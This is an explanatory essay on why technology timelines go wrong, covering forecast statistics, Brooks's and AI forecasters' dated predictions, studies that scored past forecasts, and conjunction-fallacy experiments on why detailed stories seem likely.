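# Why technology timelines are often mistaken: appealing stories, rising charts and overlooked bottlenecks

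## What a technology timeline claims

A technology timeline is a claim about when a stated technological event will happen. Companies, governments, researchers and newspapers issue timelines, and other people plan investments, careers and laws around them. Engineers also have a stricter term, the technology forecast, which *Technological forecasting* defines as a quantified prediction of the timing, character and extent of technical change, reached by reasoning that someone else could reproduce. A timeline need not meet that standard, and may be only a year that somebody mentioned in an interview.

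"The Timeline", a short essay on the website Quarter Mile, criticises how seriously people take these years. It begins with an invented story set in the summer of 1903, in which Orville and Wilbur Wright are sitting in a bar in Dayton, Ohio. They can build an aeroplane with a powerful engine, but they cannot work out how to give the pilot any real control. Orville suggests a wind tunnel. Wilbur thinks they are still a long way off, since 1910 has always been "the most optimistic timeline". So the brothers potter about in their garage, more ambitious engineers build the first aeroplane, and nobody today remembers the Wrights.

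According to the essay, people love timelines, especially those with rising charts. Technologists in particular talk as though inventions will arrive on a set date, with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) in 5 years and fusion power in 50. The essay argues that they forget someone made these dates up, and that they could make up their own. It also claims that 99 percent of the experts turn out completely wrong, but gives no count to support that figure.

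The essay's one real example is a New York Times editorial of October 1903, which put the flying machine one to ten million years away, 69 days before the Wrights flew. According to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, the editorial's writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, or ten thousand if it had no wings at all, and scaled up from there. Both of the essay's aviation dates, the invented 1910 and the editorial's real prediction, were too late. The present-day timelines it mocks, with their charts going up and to the right, seem more likely to be too early. Any account of why people trust dates too much has to explain both kinds of error.

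### The forms of a timeline

The simplest timeline is a point date, which names one year and gives no probabilities. The time between making a forecast and the date it names is the forecast span, so "Fusion in 50 years" is a point date with a forecast span of fifty years. A range gives an earliest and a latest year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used these two ends separately in a long list of dated predictions he published in January 2018, writing "NET 2030" for no earlier than 2030 and "BY 2040" for no later than 2040. A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over all the years in which the event might happen.

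People who hold a distribution still tend to be asked for a single year, and they have at least three to choose from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster is estimating when a robot will be able to clear the dinner table in an ordinary home, and allows only six possible years to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
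| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% | 35% |
| 2033 | 20% | 55% |
| 2038 | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 15% | 90% |
| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2030. The median, the first year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, is 2033. The mean weights each year by its probability: 0.10 × 2028 + 0.25 × 2030 + 0.20 × 2033 + 0.20 × 2038 + 0.15 × 2050 + 0.10 × 2080 = 2040. The same person can therefore honestly answer 2030, 2033 or 2040 without changing her beliefs. Although 2030 is the most likely year, she thinks the robot will probably arrive later, because she gives it only a 35 percent chance of arriving by then. If she moved the last tenth of her probability from 2080 to 2180, the mean would rise to 2050, but the mode and median would not change. If she assigned that tenth to "never", there would be no finite mean.

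Real distributions have this lopsided shape too. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80 percent of his probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks no single number sums this up. He writes that academics may hope the public will hear a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the date when they may start complaining that the technology hasn't arrived.

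Mixing up these statistics has already produced misleading news. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress. By then his median for AGI had slipped to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. When the group published new forecasts some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with new figures based on medians and reported a delay. The group objected to this comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 overstates the delay by a year because it starts from his mode instead of his median.

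A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. For example, the robot forecaster might think there is a 60 percent chance that funding continues, and that the robot has a 75 percent chance of arriving by 2033 if funding continues and a 25 percent chance if it stops. Her overall figure is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55, the 55 percent in the table. A reader who overlooks the condition will think her overall figure is 75 percent. If funding stops, nobody can check the 75 percent against what happens, because it applied only if funding continued.

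Forecasters often don't state the conditions their predictions depend on. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would come no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he admits that he had expected research funders to recognize the coming shortage of care workers and pay for the basic science. They did not, and he now expects the robot much later.

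### Which event the date refers to

Even a careful distribution is of little use until the reader knows what event is being predicted. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people jump between four processes that run at very different speeds, which leads to outrageously wrong predictions.

Research comes first. Brooks estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a hard step on the way can add decades. He counts sixty years of research behind today's large language models, the systems that run chatbots, and recalls that people declared the work dead many times. Hype develops much faster. In mid-2025, no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for "AI agents", programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A year later, almost every AI advertisement he saw on a bus was about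 them.

Deployment at scale, the step from a well-engineered product to mass use, is also slow. Brooks allows twenty years or more for software, even though a further copy costs nothing to make, because businesses wait to see how others fare or do not want to change how they work. Bell Labs began the Unix operating system in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy is slowest. Household electricity and the shipping container each needed more than fifty years of continuous use at scale to do it.

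These spans are one experienced man's rules of thumb, and he has misjudged the pace of change himself. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* records that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He had not foreseen that growth, which was 38 percent a year. The distinction between the processes is more reliable than the number of years he gives for each. Others who study forecasting have also seen a need for it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) revised a 1969 definition of technology forecasting to include the rate of diffusion, meaning how fast a technology spreads.

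The two events that usually matter most are demonstration (the first working example) and deployment (routine use at scale). A forecast can be right about the first and wrong about the second. Brooks's 2018 list had private companies taking a few handfuls of paying customers on suborbital flights, short hops to the edge of space, no earlier than 2020, and flying more than once a week by 2026. Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin have each carried more than fifty people, but weekly service has not followed. Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024, and in January 2026 Blue Origin announced a two-year pause to concentrate on the Moon. Combining both predictions into "space tourism by the early 2020s" would have let a forecaster claim either success or failure.

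Decades can pass between a technology's demonstration and its everyday use. Visitors to the New York World's Fair saw a videophone in 1964, but it failed to displace the telephone. Commentators explained that nobody wanted to put on make-up before taking a call. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern describes watching his aunt use an ordinary phone in 2012 to video chat with her daughter half a continent away. He concludes that the early devices were just not good enough.

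Brooks's better entries avoid this problem by giving each event its own date. He predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035.

### How a timeline fails

Timelines commonly fail by predicting a technology too early. Gwern quotes an observer of the phone industry who expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and "was disappointed over and over again" until, suddenly, they did. Investors who are too early can lose as much as those who are wrong altogether. Investors in Pets.com believed that Americans would buy dog food online, and they lost everything, but Chewy, which sells mainly pet food, went public in 2019 with billions in revenue. Gwern concludes that forecasters are often surprisingly good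 at predicting what will come and poor at predicting when. But his examples are mostly ideas that eventually worked, so they cannot show how often a predicted technology arrives at all. For example, the companies that set out to build Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel through tubes, have all closed.

A timeline can also be too late, as the 1903 editorial was. This error is harder to see in the record, because someone who gives up on a project after reading a discouraging date leaves behind no failed prediction and usually no project. The form of a forecast may also hide an error. A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. In 2018, Brooks gave two such dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036. He now thinks both were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those years arrive.

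Sometimes what arrives by the predicted date differs from what was predicted. "Self-driving car" once meant a family car that needed no driver, on board or remote, but it now means a taxi service. The leading one, Waymo, employs people who can send commands to a car when its software can't handle a situation, and pays gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. "Flying car" once meant a vehicle that could also use the road, but the current designs are electric helicopters without wheels. Brooks calls such cases "hemming and hawing" and wants credit for having said that the original thing would take longer. He has a point, though the label is also convenient for him. His 2018 list put a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032. Whether Waymo has already refuted that depends on how much remote help a car can have and still count as driverless.

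Other timelines are too vague for anyone to judge. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from the valley and sensibly plan for it, but once the mist thickens they cannot agree on whether they are inside. He prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which he describes loosely, for instance as AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that people would argue for years over that threshold too. Ord agreed that it was vague, but argued that a precise test, such as AI able to replace 99 percent of today's fully remote jobs, has two problems. It makes the date depend on the last few, most unusual jobs, and it requires a second forecast to get from the test to what people care about.

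The AI Futures Project has tried for something in between. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is specific enough to argue about, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which option it would pick.

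A date can therefore go wrong in several ways before anyone asks why people believed it. On that question there are three explanations to test:

- A dated story is easy to believe, because concrete details make a prediction feel likelier even though each one is a further thing that has to come true.
- A rising chart seems to fix the date by itself, because readers extrapolate, carrying the line past the last data point until it meets the height they have in mind.
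- Bottlenecks, the unsolved or slow components that hold back the whole, drop out of view, and above all the problem of control, which is to keep a working system stable and doing what its operator intends.

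## How accurate technology forecasts have been

According to Quarter Mile, 99 percent of experts turn out to be completely wrong. People who make claims like this usually support them with a list of famous blunders. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), an article from the Experimental Aircraft Association, contains a typical list. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, and in 1902 he told a newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. In January 1900 the British automotive engineer William Worby Beaumont said that the present generation would not fly and that no practical engineer would devote himself to the problem. The Wright brothers' father, a bishop, held that flying was for angels.

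A list of failed forecasts cannot show how often forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out the forecasts that came true. If 1,000 people made predictions and 900 were right, the other 100 would still give an editor enough quotations for an article, and it would look just like one about a group in which only 10 were right. Lists of failed aviation forecasts also consist of pessimists, because aeroplanes succeeded. An engineer who in 1967 dismissed the idea of putting people into hibernation for months would have been right so far, but nobody would quote him.

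Defenders of forecasting also pick their examples selectively. Muehlhauser observed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that they list a few predictions that look prescient in hindsight. A fair test has to score every forecast in a set chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out.

### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate all of them. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently gave each forecast a mark of 1 for "Bingo" (a truly remarkable prediction that has come true),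 2 for "Okay" (a good prediction that has come true), 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops" or 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average mark of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

Under this rule, a single dissenting judge can make a forecast fail. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is (7 × 2 + 3) / 8 = 2.125, and the forecast fails. If one of the seven had said "Bingo" instead, the average would have been exactly 2, and the forecast would have passed. A bold forecast that impresses some judges can therefore pass despite a dissenting judge more easily than a dull one. The date works only as a deadline, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 counts the same as one that arrived in 1999. Because every item on the list was due by 2000, the only timing error the panel could find was excessive optimism.

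Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the gap to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967, which Kahn and Wiener could follow.

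Kahn and Wiener were much more confident in their list than this result justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on it. A second list suggests that they meant this as a probability. As Muehlhauser points out, it contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6, or 17 to 83 percent, so they must have given each of the 100 likelier innovations more than 83 percent. For comparison, untrained people who claim to be 90 percent sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

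The Tauri Group, a consultancy, did a larger study, which its analyst Carie Mullins reported to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy, a website on the space business, her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They set aside 187 as too vague or incomplete to assess, and could check 1,055 of the remaining 2,092 against later evidence. The team judged each forecast by whether the event had happened near the predicted time. They compared eight forecasting methods with a theoretical random guess, and six did significantly better. But Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, and accuracy seemed to depend on chance or on something the team had not recorded.

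Mullins also co-wrote *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same line of research. It examined nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, its span and the field of technology. Only method and span had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they covered shorter spans. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though nothing in the data explained why.

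The most favourable result concerns military technology. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines predictions made by several writers in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems and electronic warfare. Experts assessed the predictions using open literature and rated their average accuracy at 0.76. Accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies for physical effects. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a short paper for the NATO Defense College, reports accuracy of 76 percent or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

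The average accuracy of 0.76 may differ from the share of forecasts that came true. If assessors give partial credit, forecasts that are each three-quarters right will average 0.75 even though none is wholly right. The study also appeared in 2018, so the assessors were judging predictions for 2020 two years early. Military forecasts may be more likely to come true than others, because planners who believe a forecast can fund the weapon it predicts. Kott and Perconti, formerly chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, recommend such forecasts for managing long-term research, so they have some stake in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong.

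### Too late as often as too early

Fye and colleagues found that the forecasts in their sample overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it, although most people who distrust timelines expect them to be too optimistic. If this holds generally, adding ten years to every forecast date would make some forecasts more accurate and about as many less accurate.

However, this finding is weaker than it first appears, because it concerns how often forecasts missed in each direction, not by how much. A forecast that a technology will arrive in ten years can be too pessimistic by at most ten years, unless the technology already exists, but it can be too optimistic by any number of years. The comparison also seems to cover only events that eventually happened. A technology that never arrives has no date to compare with the forecast, and counting such cases as too optimistic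 would shift the result toward over-optimism.

Some of the "too late" verdicts may even come from the scoring. Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins to do a follow-up in 2018, modelled on the 2013 study, and his notes on it describe some odd judgments. For example, someone forecast in 1975 that the network of deep-space communication stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. It did, but it already had them in 1972. The evaluators took the forecast to mean that the network would first have the antennas in about 1985, so they marked it wrong by 13 years.

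Another forecast, from 1978, said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close. The evaluators instead looked at when the figure first reached about 55 percent, which was in 1985. Their rule allowed an error of 30 percent, apparently of the forecast span. If that is right, the twelve-year forecast was allowed an error of 3.6 years and missed by five years. The evaluators recorded both cases as events that came sooner than predicted. If Fye and colleagues scored their own sample in this way, part of the symmetry they found would be an artefact of the scoring.

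They also found that methods collecting expert judgment produced the most forecasts whose events came about, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. A timeline usually combines these two questions of whether and when. Gwern had drawn a similar contrast between "what" and "when" from anecdotes, and here it appears in a systematic sample.

This might be because experts know only part of what determines a date. A battery chemist knows which designs are chemically possible and which laboratories are working on them, but the year a battery goes on sale also depends on factories, regulators and customers. A trend of falling prices can suggest a year, but only for a product that already has a price. This limits the comparison, because forecasters extrapolate where measurements exist, and technologies with long records of measurement may be easier to date. Nobody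 randomly divided one set of questions between the two methods, and Muehlhauser gives the lack of such experiments as one reason he learned so little from old forecasts.

It is also unclear how much accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores of the political and economic forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected, and was surprised by how little the experts got worse over longer spans. Tetlock is often cited for the claim that expert predictions decline toward chance about five years out. The experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead, and about 16 on questions that mostly looked three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that their forecasts captured fell from roughly 16 to 13 percent. Open Philanthropy found no clear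 relationship between accuracy and span in its staff's predictions. But forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who look twenty years ahead may stick to safer ones.

### Why the percentages differ

Evaluators disagree widely about the record of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers and human longevity. An admirer, Peter Diamandis, counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", for a total of 86 percent. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and put the figure at 7 percent. Other evaluators scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They found about as many true as false among those for 2009, but almost three false for every true one among those for 2019. Accuracy figures evidently depend a good deal on how lenient the evaluator is.

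How the date is scored matters just as much. Under Albright's rule, a forecast is right if the event happens by the deadline, whereas a forecast of a single year, read literally, is right only if the event happens in that year. Even the imaginary robot forecaster gave her most likely year, 2030, only a 25 percent chance. If she had given each of a hundred years the same chance, any single year would have been wrong 99 percent of the time, although her forecast might have been sensible. Quarter Mile's figure is plausible if dates are read literally and far too high under the other rules. Kahn and Wiener got close to half their list right.

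Evaluators also have to decide how to treat vague predictions, which they either drop or count as misses. Results in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* show the effect of this choice. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research firm Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions in it. Karnofsky's percentages for predictions at least 30 years ahead exclude unclear cases, while the last column of the table counts them as failures.

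| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Unclear | Correct, leaving out unclear | Correct, counting unclear as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The percentages are therefore better evidence about whether predictions came true than about when they did.

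Karnofsky considers this a respectable record, because many of the predictions were hard to make. Arb rated each for difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Among those rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky mainly argues that overconfidence and a lack of foresight are separate faults. Kahn and Wiener were mistaken to call nearly everything on their list very likely, but the list would still have been useful to anyone who treated each prediction as roughly an even bet.

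Luu disagrees about the foresight. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He gave Kurzweil 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had been too vague to score, or had predicted things too far away. Some people he picked from memory did better, including the software engineer Steve Yegge with 50 percent, but he admits that picking them this way may have biased the choice. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims and keeping his own predictions very conservative.

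Caplan's perfect score shows why a percentage means little without a baseline, the score that some simple method would get on the same questions. Anyone can be right by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Tetlock's questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew that a random guess would be right a third of the time. Kahn and Wiener's list has no baseline, because nobody polled ordinary engineers in 1967 on the same 100 innovations. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random-guess model of Fye and colleagues. Karnofsky concedes that he had to judge by eye how hard the predictions were. He was also not neutral, because he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time and was defending its long-range forecasts about AI.

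Muehlhauser concluded that past forecasting exercises teach us little, and he doubts whether their results would apply to present forecasters, who may have different training and ask different questions. Kott and Perconti are much more optimistic but share part of his concern, warning that research groups cannot compare their assessments as long as each uses its own method. Serious long-range forecasters seem to have often got a third to a half of their predictions right, and a larger share of those about computing. None of the studies supports a precise success rate for timelines in general.

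### Accountability and incentives

Quarter Mile also claims that nobody really holds forecasters accountable, and the evidence supports this. Muehlhauser found that the people who wrote or funded the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had apparently never checked the studies' accuracy. In many cases there had been no concrete plan to check.

Loose wording often makes forecasts impossible to check. In 1964 forecasters predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet would make that true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Forecasters that year also predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a reliable forecast may be wrong. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide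 in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But precise wording isn't always enough. In 1980 forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and the evaluators could not find counts for that exact year.

Few of the old forecasts included probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement, and the landing was a disaster. A forecaster who writes only that something is "likely" can claim success if it happens without having to admit an error if it doesn't.

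Even when forecasts are scored, the scoring rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that a technology has a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2035. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the technology arrives and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If she says 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100 percent, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, so she does better by being honest. But if the judges use the gap without squaring it, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for saying 100 percent. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Muehlhauser found studies whose organisers intended to check the results but had not used a proper rule.

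Outside such studies, a forecaster can benefit greatly from predicting an early date long before anyone can test the prediction. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on US weapons programmes, lists strategic misrepresentation by programme managers seeking resources among the causes of over-optimism. By the time a twenty-year forecast comes due, the manager who made it has usually left the job. Luu noticed that futurists with poor records rarely examined their errors in public. They promoted their next predictions by citing a few earlier ones that had come true, or sounded as if they had. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had changed the date to 2029. He was still a popular forecaster, although his predicted date had moved back 18 years in the 15 years since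 his first forecast.

Some institutions keep a record of their forecasts. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and related events. Muehlhauser had conceded in 2019 that many of the organisation's forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One of the clearer predictions was a 20 percent chance that researchers would run at least one human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, in which they deliberately infect volunteers, by 1 July 2022. The staff had scored 743 of the 1,345 predictions that were ready for scoring.

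## Why a dated story is convincing

A company that expects to sell household robots in 2032 can announce the year alone, or it can describe how it will get there: a better robotic hand in 2028, a successful trial in 2029, and so on. The longer version is usually more persuasive. One explanation of why people trust timelines too much is that it shouldn't be. The argument has three premises:

- Details make a future easier to picture.
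- People treat a future they can easily picture as a probable one.
- Each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story, or at best leaves it unchanged.

If all three premises are true, adding a sentence to a story can make it both more convincing and less likely. The first two premises are claims about psychology, so they need to be tested by experiment, while the third follows from arithmetic.

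### The arithmetic of a story

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this rule, called the conjunction rule, holds whether or not the events influence each other.

Suppose the robot company's plan has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent. A reader who finds every step believable may well think the whole plan is about 80 percent likely to succeed. Even if each step had a 90 percent chance, the plan would have only a 59 percent chance.

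The calculation depends on the words "if the earlier ones have succeeded". If 80 percent were each step's chance taken by itself, the chance of all five succeeding could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. It would be 80 percent if the steps always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they all depended on the same funding. If exactly one step failed every time, the chance would be 0, which is possible because the five 20 percent chances of failure add up to 100 percent. Multiplying the chances without checking how the steps are connected can therefore make a plan look worse than it is.

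The 33 percent also applies only to the plan as described, and the robot might arrive by 2032 in some other way. If the other ways have a combined 15 percent chance, the company has a 48 percent chance of meeting its date. Showing that a story is improbable is therefore not enough to show that its date is wrong.

### The conjunction experiments

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983.

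The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters rated the more specific event over three times as likely, even though the suspension must happen for both events to happen.

The differences on other questions were smaller but in the same direction. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, but at 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students at the University of British Columbia put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, while other students put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

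A detail adds most to a story when it seems to explain the outcome, and has much less effect by itself. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58 percent chose it. Another group of students answered a version with two unrelated men, in which one had had the heart attack and the other was over 55. Only 29 percent of them made the mistake. Both versions contained the same number of details, but in the first the man's age helped to explain his heart attack.

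Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this happens because people find it more natural to ask how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely the two events are together. Their answer to the easier question is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the harder one.

Another possible reason is that people average probabilities when they should multiply them. *Burdensome Details*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses an experiment in which 68 percent of people thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut money for local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. Yudkowsky measures the absurdity of a claim in bits, where each bit halves its probability. Suppose the cut has a one in 2 chance (1 bit) and the support for unwed mothers has a one in 16 chance (4 bits). Together they have 5 bits, or a one in 32 chance. Someone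 who averages the bits gets 2.5, or about 18 percent. For that person, adding the unsurprising claim raises the apparent probability from 6 percent to 18, while the real probability falls to 3.

But averaging cannot explain every result. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile that season was just over four minutes. Almost half thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than they thought either event was when considered separately. If they had averaged the probabilities of the two events, their answer would have fallen between them.

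These experiments show how much a cause can add to a forecast's credibility. They do not test what a date adds, because any year in a question was the same in both versions.

### Imagining an outcome

Participants in the conjunction experiments read someone else's story, while those in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll 1978) imagined an outcome themselves. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

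In his second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the imagined outcome as well made no further difference. The students who only imagined the outcome may have supplied explanations too, since a person who pictures Carter winning probably pictures some way for him to win. That could explain why the result differs from that of the heart attack question, where the explanation mattered a great deal.

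Most people hear about a predicted technology many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied this kind of repetition with 30 students, using imagined personal events instead of technologies. Each student invented 90 scenes that might happen within five years, each involving a person, a place and an object they knew. A third of the scenes had to be pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day the students imagined half of the scenes four times and the other half once, then rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

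| Type of scene | Plausibility after imagining it once | After imagining it four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise in plausibility was statistically significant for pleasant and unpleasant scenes but not for neutral ones. The emotional scenes had started out less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition closed the gap. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in how easily the scenes came to mind, how detailed they were and, above all, how emotionally stirring they were. The scenes became more detailed even though the students had been told not to add anything.

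This result fits the first two premises well, but the evidence is correlational and comes from 30 people thinking about their own lives. Szpunar and Schacter also asked about plausibility instead of probability, because they expected the students to rate most invented scenes as very unlikely. If the finding carries over to technology, frequent retelling should add more plausibility to predictions of enormous wealth or disaster than to predictions of better accounting software.

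### When a story should raise an estimate

Readers can also learn something new from a story. Suppose one of the forecasters in Istanbul had never considered that a crisis over Poland might lead to a break in relations. After reading the question, she might sensibly raise her estimate for a break from 0.14 percent to 0.6 percent, with an invasion accounting for 0.47 percentage points. These figures obey the conjunction rule. The two groups' answers are still inconsistent, but the forecasters who saw the shorter question may have made the mistake by overlooking Poland. If so, their estimate was too low, and the story led to a better one.

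This defence works only when different people answer the two questions. It does not cover the students who compared a heart attack with a heart attack at over 55, because they saw both options and could learn nothing new about the shorter one from the longer one.

People may also understand the questions differently from the experimenters. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* suggests that some people read "an invasion and a suspension" as asking how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion. Others might read a plain option as excluding the more detailed one. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's early studies, most people thought a description more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. Tversky and Kahneman concede that these people may have taken "teacher" to mean a teacher of other subjects.

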